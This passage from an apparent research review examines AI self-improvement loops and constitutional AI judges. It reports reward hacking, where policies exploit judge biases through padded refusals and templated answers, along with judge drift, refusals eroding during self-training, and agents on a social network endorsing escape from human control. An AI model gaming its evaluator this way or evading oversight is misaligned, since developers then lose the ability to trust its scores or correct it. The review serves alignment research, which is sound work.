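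Different ways of asking the same model to judge answers caught different mistakes. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gap was 5.3 points with multiple choice, 2.8 with a reasoned score, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both. A single form of question evidently misses some of what a model can tell about an answer, which is a reason to vary the wording of a constitutional judge's instructions.

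### A model of how the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, treat the gap as a force that drives training and weakens as it closes. They measure the policy by U_s, the average uncertainty of its ordinary answers, meaning their negative log probability. They measure the judge by U_v, the uncertainty of the answers that it helps to select from several attempts. The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and both quantities fall at rates that depend on it:

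$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b)$$

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants fitted to the data, with α larger than β. The policy therefore catches up with the judge, and the improvement levels off exponentially. If G_0 is the starting gap, the policy's uncertainty falls in total by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

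Suppose b is zero, the policy starts at 1.0 and the judge at 0.6. If the judge never improves, β is zero and the policy ends at 0.6, where the judge began. If the judge improves half as fast as the policy, both end at 0.2. The equations can describe either a fixed ceiling or limited compounding, depending on whether training improves the judge.

The equations don't hold for every value, though. If the judge improves three quarters as fast as the policy, the formula gives a final uncertainty of −0.6, but a negative log probability can't be below zero. Sun and colleagues say they chose the equations to match observed behaviour instead of deriving them from how networks learn. Exponential curves closely fitted ten epochs of training for one small model, Phi-4-mini. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on a set of competition problems, the same ones it had trained on without their answers.

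A more serious limitation is that "capability" in these equations means confidence, so a model that grew more confident in its wrong answers would follow the same curve. The fit supports the claim that self-training levels off, but we would need to compare the model's answers with known correct ones to find out how accurate it is at that plateau.

Among three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, the one that had already gone through reinforcement learning improved by far the slowest, so a finished assistant may have less untapped ability than a raw model. Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. This changed final accuracy by between −0.8 and +3.4 points on average, with the clearest gains on the harder problems, where DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead. Using these answers early or late in training made little difference.

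### Logic puzzles with no outside answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test of a closed loop. The researchers used puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The solver must work out which are which from what they say. Computers can generate endless puzzles of this kind, each with a unique solution, and make them harder by adding islanders. They gave a model only the puzzles, had it judge its own solutions, and trained it to prefer those it had accepted. For comparison, they ran the same training but judged the solutions against the true answers.

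| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round, own verdicts | 40.7% |
| One round, own verdicts with revision | 42.2% |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 44.1% |
| Easy puzzles then harder ones, own verdicts | 44.8% |
| One round, true answers | 46.6% |
| Easy puzzles then harder ones, true answers | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report a persistent gap of about 8 to 13 points, but they compare every method with the 53.3% that took two stages to reach. When the number of stages is the same, the model's own verdicts fall 6 points short of true answers in a single round and 8.5 points short in two stages. A single round with the model's own verdicts achieves about 60% of what true answers achieve.

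The judge gave several verdicts on each solution, and the researchers kept only the solutions on which enough of them agreed. Requiring more agreement made the judge more accurate, so some of its errors varied from one verdict to the next. The judge also improved after one round of training, as the compounding view predicts. But the gains shrank over successive rounds, from 9.7 points to 2.6 to 0.8, even with the best setting in each round. With other settings, the model did worse after the third round than after the second.

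Size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model rose from 7.8% to 8.4% with the best setting and got worse with the others. The 12-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5% to 52.8% when it criticised and revised its solutions, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. This is encouraging for constitutional AI, whose first stage also has a model criticise and revise its own answers. However, the run with true answers involved no revision, so part of the result may come from having better solutions to choose from and not from a better judge.

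Outside these puzzles, the gains were much smaller. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 prompts that included proofs and open-ended science questions. It gained 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on problems involving tables, but lost 0.2 on school mathematics. They suspect that the judge could not distinguish a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one, though they couldn't confirm this without reference answers. Questions about harm are at least as open-ended as the science questions in that training set.

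### Recognising a fact and recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a substantial gap between recognising facts and producing them, which appears to conflict with the trivia result. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise a true statement before they could produce the answer. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer much sooner than the ability to recognise it.

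The researchers found the same pattern in GPT 5.4, a model OpenAI released in 2026. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it answered correctly 50% of the time. When shown a score and asked to verify it, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. More reasoning did not meaningfully change how often it recalled a fact or how well it verified one overall.

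If the model got each score right half the time and caught its own mistakes as well as it caught the planted ones, these figures imply that filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. Neither condition is guaranteed. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested judgments of answers that someone else supplied, including the right one, while Song and colleagues tested judgments of answers that the model had produced. A model's own wrong answers are the ones it finds plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject. And if it never produces the right answer to a question, its judge has no right answer to accept. A constitutional judge also evaluates answers from a closely related policy, so the trivia result is the better guide to how well it can judge factual answers.

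Davidson and colleagues also retrained models on changed versions of the facts. The models then gave the new answers, but when acting as judges they still accepted the old ones too. If principles behave like facts here, a developer who amends a constitution could end up with a judge that approves answers that follow either the old version or the new one.

### AI feedback from a judge no larger than the policy

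Preferences have no answer key, so researchers have to ask people which outputs they prefer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained a policy, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, on preference labels from other versions of PaLM 2. People then compared its summaries with those of the untrained policy. They preferred the trained policy's summaries 71% of the time when the largest version supplied the labels and 68% when the labeller was the same size as the policy, a difference that was not statistically significant.

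This is surprising, because the small labeller was much less accurate. On summaries, its choices matched people's 62.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a medium-sized labeller and 78.0% for the largest. All three were at least as large as the policy. A plausible explanation is that many of the small labeller's errors were random, and a preference model trained on thousands of labels averages out random errors. For example, the small labeller tended to favour an answer because of its position, which the researchers countered by showing each pair in both orders.

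Lee and colleagues also ran one strict test of self-improvement. They used the same copy of PaLM 2 XS as the starting policy and as the judge, which scored each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. People preferred the trained model's replies in helpful dialogue 66% of the time. The judge's scores must therefore have favoured answers that people like better than the model's usual ones. Some of this may be because both the judge and people favour longer answers, since models trained on AI feedback tended to write more. In their main comparisons, however, Lee and colleagues still found an improvement after adjusting for length.

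AI feedback did better than human feedback on harmlessness, with 88% of answers rated harmless against 76%. This result came only from the largest labeller, so it provides little evidence about whether the small model could have judged its own answers.

Such gains may come from using a stronger judge. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues more specifically that the judge was often stronger than the model whose answers the policy first learned from. This objection applies to the harmlessness result and most of the summarisation results, but not to the test in which a single model both answered and judged.

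Later work is consistent with both points. Song and colleagues confirmed with their pairings that a stronger judge widens the gap, so a study that uses a stronger judge cannot be evidence of self-improvement. Qi and colleagues used puzzles to show that a model can still gain a good deal from its own verdicts. Anthropic showed the same in an experiment where Claude Sonnet 4 learned from answers it had rewritten itself, although people chose which of those datasets to keep.

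*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes another way to avoid needing a stronger critic. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat first answers the request, then criticises other answers by comparing them with its own, under a principle as general as "best for humanity". The paper reports high-quality labels and better policies trained on them. But a judge that uses its own answer as the reference is likely to approve of any mistake it would have made itself, so repeating the judgement may not remove its errors.

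### Constitutional AI on small open models

Most replications on small models use a strong judge, so they don't fully test whether a weak one is enough. In Zhang's replication on Llama 3-8B, which ended in repeated sign-offs, GPT-4o supplied the preference labels, so only the critiques and revisions tested the small model's own judgement. Zhang concludes that small models may struggle with self-improvement because their output isn't good enough to learn from.

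*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a student project at Stanford, tested a remedy that the earlier paper had suggested. GPT-4o-mini removed loops, emojis and broken fragments from about 22,000 of the small model's responses, under instructions never to make a response more or less willing to help. It cleaned the revisions before the first stage of training and the pairs of answers before the second, to keep faults from passing between stages. GPT-4o again chose the less harmful answer in each pair.

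Training went smoothly. By the end, the model favoured the answer that GPT-4o had chosen in 68% of pairs, and its output probabilities had not narrowed much. But these figures come from the training run, and the report gives no results on new prompts, so it does not show that the finished model stopped repeating itself or was as harmless as the earlier one. The earlier model's usefulness score fell only from 6.8 to 6.6 on first replies but from 5.3 to 4.3 on follow-up replies, so a test with single questions would have missed most of the loss.

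Each of these is a small study of one model, possibly by the same person, and neither tests the full self-improvement loop. At most they suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model of that generation could not supply clean enough text for its own training. Results from other small models are similar: some overlooked harm in their own critiques, the smallest had no gap in Song and colleagues' tests, and the 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing on logic puzzles. However, the size at which judging starts to help probably depends on the task and on how the developers trained the model, as Qi and colleagues cite studies in which models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved.

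### Measuring the gap for values

A gap in following written principles is easy to demonstrate, and the assistant's critique of its own wifi advice is one example. Whether models also have a gap in values is harder to establish, because J in the definition requires a true standard. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps, computational gaps such as the one in sudoku, and aesthetic gaps, as when a person can recognise great prose but not write it. They consider aesthetic gaps hard to measure objectively, and the same may well be true of gaps in moral judgement.

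The evidence closest to a measurement uses people's ratings as the standard. Lee and colleagues' test with a single model provides such evidence for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the best evidence is still the 2022 experiment, in which adding the second stage of training made models less harmful than training on revisions alone. The judge was not a stronger outside system, so its verdicts must have contained information about harm that the revision-trained policy wasn't using. Both results infer the gap between judging and answering from the effects of training, which can include changes in length or style.

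Ratings are also a noisy standard. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that when people scored two answers separately and then ranked them against each other, the two methods disagreed in 60% of comparisons, and AI judges were just as inconsistent. The measured gap between judging and answering could therefore depend on whether researchers asked for scores or rankings. Noise by itself makes the gap look smaller. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, and raters pick it 63% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed. If their errors are independent, the raters will agree with the judge only 56.5% of the time.

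Conversely, if the judge and the raters share a preference, such as one for reassuring phrases, the ratings will show a gap even where the judge is no better than the policy at recognizing harm.

The claim that a model's judgements contain better values than its ordinary answers is, for now, mostly an assumption, as it is in Young's theory. A more direct test would have a model answer each of a set of dilemmas many times, then filter its own answers by a principle. People who hadn't seen the principle would compare the answers that passed with the rest. The result would still depend on who those people were. If the dilemma was whether to give frank advice about using drugs more safely, and the model favoured frankness when filtering, raters who wanted such advice would prefer the answers that passed, while those who wanted a refusal would prefer the rest.

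## Whether the judge stays reliable during training

If such a test showed that a model is better at judging harm than at answering, the result would hold only for the kinds of answers that people had compared. Training then changes the answers, and in some designs the judge too, so a reliable judge can become unreliable in two ways. In overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking, the judge stays the same while the policy shifts towards answers that the judge overrates. In judge drift, the judge's standards change as developers retrain it on its own output or the policy's.

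Scores can rise while answers get worse, either because the judge has drifted or because the policy is exploiting the judge's mistakes. To tell which, a developer can save some early answers and have the judge score them again later. If the scores have changed, the judge has drifted. If they have not, but independent raters dislike the new answers that the judge rewards, the policy is exploiting the judge's mistakes.

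### How a policy exploits a fixed judge

The over-trained constitutional models of 2022 repeated stock phrases of reassurance, which looks like a case of overoptimisation. Their preference model did not change during reinforcement learning, but it apparently scored such phrases too highly.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

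$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the judge's bias (for example towards long or flattering answers), and ε is random noise. Noise mostly cancels out during training, but bias adds up. Li and colleagues had a judge check 1,000 answers against lists of requirements, 16 times each. Only 24% of the answers got the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times, but a policy trained with this judge still did well on unfamiliar tasks.

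By the same calculation that Young uses for constitutional training, a small amount of training λ changes average true quality by about

$$\lambda\,\big[\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{true}}) + \operatorname{Cov}(r_{\text{true}}, B)\big]$$

Early in training, some answers are much better than others, so the variance in quality is large enough to outweigh a moderate bias in the judge. The variance shrinks as the bad answers disappear. If the judge's bias most favours the worse of the remaining answers, the bias eventually outweighs the variance and quality starts to fall.

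Suppose an assistant gives three kinds of reply to the wifi request. A harmful reply has a true quality of 0, a refusal with an explanation has 2, and a refusal padded with reassurance has 1. The judge scores them 0, 2 and 3, so its only mistake is to overrate padding. Training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(λJ) and rescales:

| λ | Harmful | Plain refusal | Padded refusal | Judge's average score | Average true quality |
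|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 16% | 78% | 5% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 2.11 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0% | 66% | 34% | 2.33 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 2.58 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 2.91 | 1.09 |

The judge's score keeps rising, while true quality peaks near λ = 2 and then falls. At the start, the judge ranks two answers of different kinds correctly about 98% of the time. At λ = 4, it ranks them wrongly more than 99% of the time, although the judge itself has not changed. A judge's measured accuracy therefore applies only to answers like those in the test. Anthropic's researchers checked AI judges on 438 comparisons in 2022, but that test could not show how a judge would do on an over-trained policy's answers.

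### Measurements with rubrics

In 2023, Gao and colleagues showed this rise and fall for learned reward models, using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. More recent experiments use language models as judges and give them a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge decides an answer meets. Some rubrics come directly from a constitution. For example, a method called QA-LIGN breaks a constitution down into questions to ask about each answer. Rubric experiments are therefore the closest recent evidence on what happens when a policy trains for a long time against written principles.

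In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a different set of medical questions and had both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600. In a second run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

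The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias would shift its curve up or down but could not make it fall while the other judge's curve rose. A bias that grows as the answers change could, and they accept that the two curves alone cannot rule this out. But they also found that the policy's answers became less varied and more like templates. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the summary contains.

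In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better judge helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as a fixed judge. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that three frontier models all rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

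The measure counts only newly credited criteria, so part of the rise under the weaker judge could have occurred because few real improvements were left to make. But some of the harm was real. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving when training ended.

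The two judges made similar mistakes in almost the same proportions, though the weaker judge made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three roughly equal groups: the answer met only part of the criterion, the judge inferred something the answer did not say, or the answer was only on the right topic. A constitutional judge could make the first kind of mistake by crediting an answer that is only harmless when a principle asks for one that is both harmless and helpful.

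A better judge also can't compensate for what the rubric leaves out. Even when the policy trained with the stronger judge, models preferred its answers to the untrained model's only if they graded by the rubric. Models that graded without it preferred the untrained model's answers. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The 2022 revision principles have a similar gap, since none of them covers whether an answer is true.

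### Slowing the exploitation

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers y to prompts x with the rubric C in view, then calculated how much less probable those answers became without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, C)}{\text{length of } y}$$

A Δ near zero means that the policy already answers as it would if given the rubric. In all four runs, Δ closely tracked the frontier models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weaker judge, Δ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while with the stronger judge it kept rising to the end. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weaker judge it did not show that progress had stopped. A developer could use the same calculation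 with a constitution to decide when to stop training. However, Δ measures how well the policy has absorbed the text as the policy interprets it, so it would not reveal a faulty principle or a misreading.

Yang and colleagues slowed the exploitation by hiding a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. This hardly changed the peak score, but at 8 billion parameters it raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training by up to 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science. Science scores still fell more than 16 points from their peak. The 2022 method also drew its principles at random, but it used the resulting labels to train a single preference model, so the policy faced the same scoring rule at every step.

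*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing faults in a rubric before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers repaired their principles only after over-trained models began scolding users. Repairing them beforehand would be safer, but someone would have to anticipate how a policy might exploit the wording.

When the judge is a majority vote among a model's own answers, the model can exploit it more simply, by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. The vote therefore rewards the model for converging on its favourite answer. EVOL-RL, a 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues, combines majority selection with an incentive for novelty, which can keep the answers varied but doesn't show which are correct.

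### When the judge's standards move

Judge drift could not occur in the 2022 experiments, because the judge never trained on its own verdicts. It can occur when a developer uses the newly trained model as the judge for the next round. According to Young, repeated rounds of constitutional training improve the model until it reaches its ceiling if the constitution always activates the same direction in the model's representations. But training also changes the representations, so the same words may later activate a different direction, possibly a harmful one. Young leaves the full analysis to future work.

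In Young's two-dimensional example, the good constitution activates a direction about 18 degrees from true safety. Suppose that each round of training turns this direction another 20 degrees away, a change that a developer couldn't see by reading the constitution. With λ = 1, the policy's chance of choosing the safer of two answers rises from 52.5% to 74%, 86%, 91% and 93% over four rounds, then falls to 92% and 88%. The first four judges reward safety, though less each time, and the fifth slightly rewards harm.

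In the clearest reported case of drift, Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own output until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers stayed the same. But they describe the experiment in a single paragraph about ongoing work and give no acceptance rates, number of rounds or details of the model. It is also unclear whether the first judge was accurate. If it was too lenient, the early rounds could have improved it before later rounds made it too strict.

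Drift can also make a judge too generous, as probably happened in the meta-rewarding experiment. The policy was also improving, so better answers may explain part of the rise in the judge's average score. The meta-judge increasingly preferred judgements with higher scores, which is better evidence of drift. Since one judge became stricter and the other more generous, developers can't correct for drift by assuming it always goes in one direction.

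A judge's explanations may not reveal that it has become unreliable. Li and colleagues trained another judge to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic, but accidentally took all the correct examples from one family of models and all the incorrect ones from another. The judge learned to recognise the first family's longer answers and distinctive style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test levelled off, yet its written reasoning still seemed to be about mathematics. Accuracy improved again once they balanced the sources. This fault came from the training data, not from repeated self-training, but a constitutional judge that drifts could similarly keep writing about harm while its verdicts depend on something else.

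### Safety loss in loops that reward capability

Some recent studies report that models become less safe as they train themselves. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested three small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used EVOL-RL, which trains mathematical reasoning, and Absolute Zero, in which one model both proposes and solves tasks. At the start, the models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. After 500 training steps, they refused about 70% to 75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

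Both methods rewarded only success at tasks. The standard versions of these loops had no judge of harm, so no such judge failed here. The experiment also does not show that self-training caused the weakening of the models' safeguards. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same effect. Training the same models for 500 steps with correct answers supplied from outside would show whether the closed loop made things worse, but they do not report such a comparison.

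Their other experiments, which added a separate safety reward, are more relevant to constitutional training. The added reward slowed the loss of refusals but also reduced capability gains. This suggests that accounting for harm in the reward helps, though a constitution might do better or worse than the reward model they used.

They also tried to preserve the parts of the network responsible for refusals. They identified the features in the model's activations that contributed most to refusing, less than 2% of the total. Switching these off in the Llama model cut its refusals from 96% to 49%. They then penalised any change in these features during training. Refusal rates stayed above 95%, with about the same gains in capability as before. The setting they recommend kept refusals of ordinary requests below 18%, which could still be a serious drawback in an assistant. The method resembles a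 frozen judge in that it compares the model with its starting state, but it uses activations instead of answers.

### The claimed self-evolution trilemma

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that no society of AI agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from outside correction, and unchanging safety. The paper calls this the self-evolution trilemma and offers a theorem and observations in support.

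The theorem represents ideal behaviour as a probability distribution over texts, π*, which gives nearly all its weight to safe texts. P_t is the distribution of the agents' output in round t, and the divergence D_KL(π*‖P_t) measures how unsafe the agents are. In each round, the agents draw N texts from P_t and retrain to match them. The proof first applies the closed-loop inequality, which allows information about π* to stay the same and so does not imply that safety must decline.

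The rest of the argument concerns rare safe texts. The theorem supposes that some set of safe texts A has a substantial share of π*, but that the agents produce A and similar texts with a probability of at most c/N. At exactly c/N, a round of N samples misses them all with a probability of about e^(−c), or 37% if c is 1. The proof then relies on this assumption about what happens when a round misses them:

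$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{t+1}(A) \mid \text{missed}\big] \le (1-\eta)\,P_t(A) + r_N$$

Here η is a fixed fraction and r_N is an allowance for error. The assumption already includes the decline that the theorem is supposed to explain. It also doesn't cover rounds in which the safe texts appear. If the texts in A have a combined probability of 0.1% and the agents copy the frequencies in 1,000 samples, A disappears in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, its average probability rises to about 0.158%, so the overall average is still 0.1%. A is likely to vanish eventually, as is any rare text, including a harmful one. As in Zenil's resampling result, an agent whose answers are 99% safe has a 99% chance of ending up with a safe answer.

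Divergence from π* is also a questionable measure of safety. A model that always gave the same harmless refusal would have an infinite divergence from π* if π* could produce any other text. Wang and colleagues list such a loss of variety as one of two ways divergence grows. It would make a model less useful, but few people would call it dangerous.

The paper concludes that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety if training reaches a stage where parts of the safe set have become rare. It doesn't prove that every isolated system reaches that stage, so the theorem doesn't establish that an isolated system can't stay safe. One of the paper's proposed remedies suggests that it can. The remedy is to compare the agents periodically with the original model and restore a safe earlier version if they have changed too much. An isolated system could do this with a saved copy of itself, without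 new information from outside. It might learn more slowly, but the proof doesn't show that it would have to stop learning.

One of the two sources of these observations is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where Wang and colleagues found agents developing a mock religion called Crustafarianism and agreeing with posts about breaking free of human control. These are selected conversations, and the paper doesn't count how often agents objected. It also doesn't show that any agent's parameters changed, which the theorem requires. The examples show that agents can go along with one another in conversation, which is a separate problem from the one the theorem describes.

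The other source is a 20-round experiment with Qwen3-8B. In one system, an agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them. In the other, agents stored what they had discussed in a shared memory. The researchers attacked the models with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method for getting past safeguards. In the question-and-answer system, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell. The shared-memory system lost less of its resistance to attack but more of its truthfulness. Neither system had a constitution in its reward, and the experiment did not compare them with training on outside data.

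So these studies don't show that a constitutional loop would become less safe. A constitution about harm rewards the behaviour that the capability loops didn't reward, and the 2022 models became less harmful during training. But a constitutional loop probably still puts at risk whatever its reward leaves out, which could be usefulness, accuracy or a value the constitution doesn't mention. The model in Zhang's replication became harder to attack but lost general conversational ability, partly because of the emojis in its training data.

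### Frozen, refreshed and jointly trained judges

A frozen judge cannot drift, but the policy can still exploit its mistakes. How long the judge remains useful depends on its quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' work, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. Li and colleagues argue for fixed evaluators and cite an Anthropic system in which one agent does the work and a separate, unchanging agent evaluates it. That system did much better than a single agent that did both. However, its evaluator is both separate and fixed, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping the evaluator fixed.

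Developers can also retrain the preference model between rounds on new AI labels for the policy's latest answers, as Bai and colleagues suggested. This would correct mistakes caused by a lack of suitable examples. In the wifi example, fewer than 1% of random pairs at the start compare a plain refusal with a padded one, so a preference model has little chance to learn which is better. At λ = 4, almost half of all pairs make that comparison. But if the model that supplies the labels also prefers padding, the new labels will reinforce the mistake.

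Replacing that labelling model with the latest policy could also correct its mistakes, but the judge's standards might drift. To detect drift, a developer can have each new judge re-score a set of saved answers and reject it if its verdicts have changed. However, an improved judge will also disagree with its predecessor on some answers, and the developer can't tell which is right using only information from inside the loop.

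Joint training updates the judge and the policy together, in the same parameters. The judge can then keep up with the policy's new answers and benefit from its growing skill, as proponents of the compounding view hope. But this leaves no stable point of comparison, and training for one role can interfere with the other. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) found signs of such interference in a 3-billion-parameter coding model. They trained it through a single adapter, a small set of added parameters (about 1% of the total). In one run, the model only wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed tests. In the other, it also learned to choose the better of two programs and to repair failed ones.

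After five rounds, the combined training had moved the model about 34 times as far from its starting point as the other run had, measured by KL divergence, despite a stronger penalty for such movement. The average length of its programs during training fell from 185 to 95 tokens, and to 86 after a sixth round, while the average in the other run stayed near 180. From the first round to the sixth, the success rate under combined training rose from 59% to 70% on training problems but fell from 79.9% to 77.4% on a separate benchmark, slightly below the original model's 79.6%. The model also became no better at repairing programs.

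The policy changed because it shared parameters with other tasks, especially repair, which had 20 times the weight of comparison. This was not judge drift or exploitation of a model's opinions, since the reward came from running the code. The evidence is limited to one model and one random seed, and the combined run included more training updates. A gap of 2 to 4 points on the benchmark is only 3 to 7 problems. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving each role its own adapter on a shared base model, which would let the judge learn without directly changing how the policy writes. They know of no study that has tried this for code.

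## What outside signal would lift the limit, and how much of it

When a retrained judge disagrees with its predecessor, a developer needs evidence from outside the loop to tell which is right. People, programs that check outputs, events in the world and other models can all supply some. These sources correct different mistakes, and a large number of verdicts often contains much less information than its size suggests.

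### What a signal has to supply

A signal S can raise a model's limit only by I(X;S|Z_t), the information S carries about the target beyond what the model already has. Li and colleagues want this amount to stay positive in every round, so they ask that the signal not change freely along with the model. But even a stable signal can stop adding information. Once a model has learned everything in a fixed file of 10,000 human labels, another pass adds nothing. A test suite that can run any new program keeps adding information as long as the model still writes programs that fail.

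The model's mistakes also change during training. Early on, it gives both harmful answers and refusals, so labels that distinguish the two are useful. Once it always refuses, the developer needs labels that distinguish good refusals from padded ones.

Outside signals don't have to come from people. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) distinguishes a system that works without people from one that has no contact with evidence. A machine that reads instruments and runs its own experiments may need little human help and still detect its own errors. But a large body of real data corrects little if it repeats what the model already represents.

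### When another opinion changes the answer

Take the yes/no questions again, with a model that is right on 80% of them. Add a reviewer who is right on 70%, and whose mistakes are independent of the model's. The two agree on 62% of questions. The model's answer has a 90% chance of being right when the reviewer agrees with it and a 63% chance when he disagrees. Using the uncertainty function h from before, his report adds

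$$h(0.62) - h(0.7) \approx 0.958 - 0.881 = 0.077 \text{ bits}$$

per question. Yet accuracy stays at 80%, because the model's answer is the better bet even when the reviewer disagrees. The model has learned only how sure to be, which helps if it can decline to answer.

Several reviewers who are each less accurate than the model can together raise its accuracy well past its old limit, if their mistakes are independent. With a second reviewer of the same quality as the first, both disagree with the model on 17% of questions. That 17% consists of 9.8% where the reviewers are right and 7.2% where the model is right, so siding with them raises accuracy to 82.6%. Five such reviewers would raise it to about 88% and ten to about 93%, if the model weighs their reports correctly.

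This depends heavily on their independence. Suppose the second reviewer merely copies the first, but the model treats the two reports as separate evidence. It then gives way whenever they disagree with it, and its accuracy falls to 70%. Real reviewers lie somewhere between these cases. Let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Siding with two reviewers who both disagree changes the model's accuracy by

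$$0.2\,(0.49 + 0.21\rho) - 0.8\,(0.09 + 0.21\rho) = 0.026 - 0.126\,\rho$$

so it helps only if ρ is below about 0.21.

### Different models make similar mistakes

AI judges are about that similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, and had them choose the better answer in 1,133 pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. To express this as a number of independent judges, they use

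$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ the average correlation. Ten judges come out as about 3.5. This describes how precisely their votes estimate an average, and does not predict how often the majority is right.

Stronger judges shared even more of their errors. On 400 of the pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. Three independent judges this accurate would reach about 98% by majority vote, but these reached 93%.

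The results for safety are more discouraging. On 300 pairs from a dataset of safety preferences, the same three models averaged 71%, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A majority vote of six frontier models and five small ones was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the six frontier models alone, a difference of only about a dozen pairs. If that difference holds up, a developer who wants a second constitutional judge may do better with a weaker model that makes different mistakes than with another frontier model.

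Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since the official answer could be wrong when three good judges all reject it. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they report this for the small open models. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few bad labels could account for many of the apparent errors.

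Earlier studies found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that their mistakes become more similar as capability rises, even across developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, and found that language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

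The same paper lists several possible causes, including shared training data and unwritten conventions that human raters follow. A developer can address the unwritten conventions by adding them to the constitution. Adding a third or fourth judge would not help, because none of the judges would have information about the conventions.

### What each kind of signal can correct

| Signal | What it can correct in a constitutional system | What it costs |
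|---|---|---|
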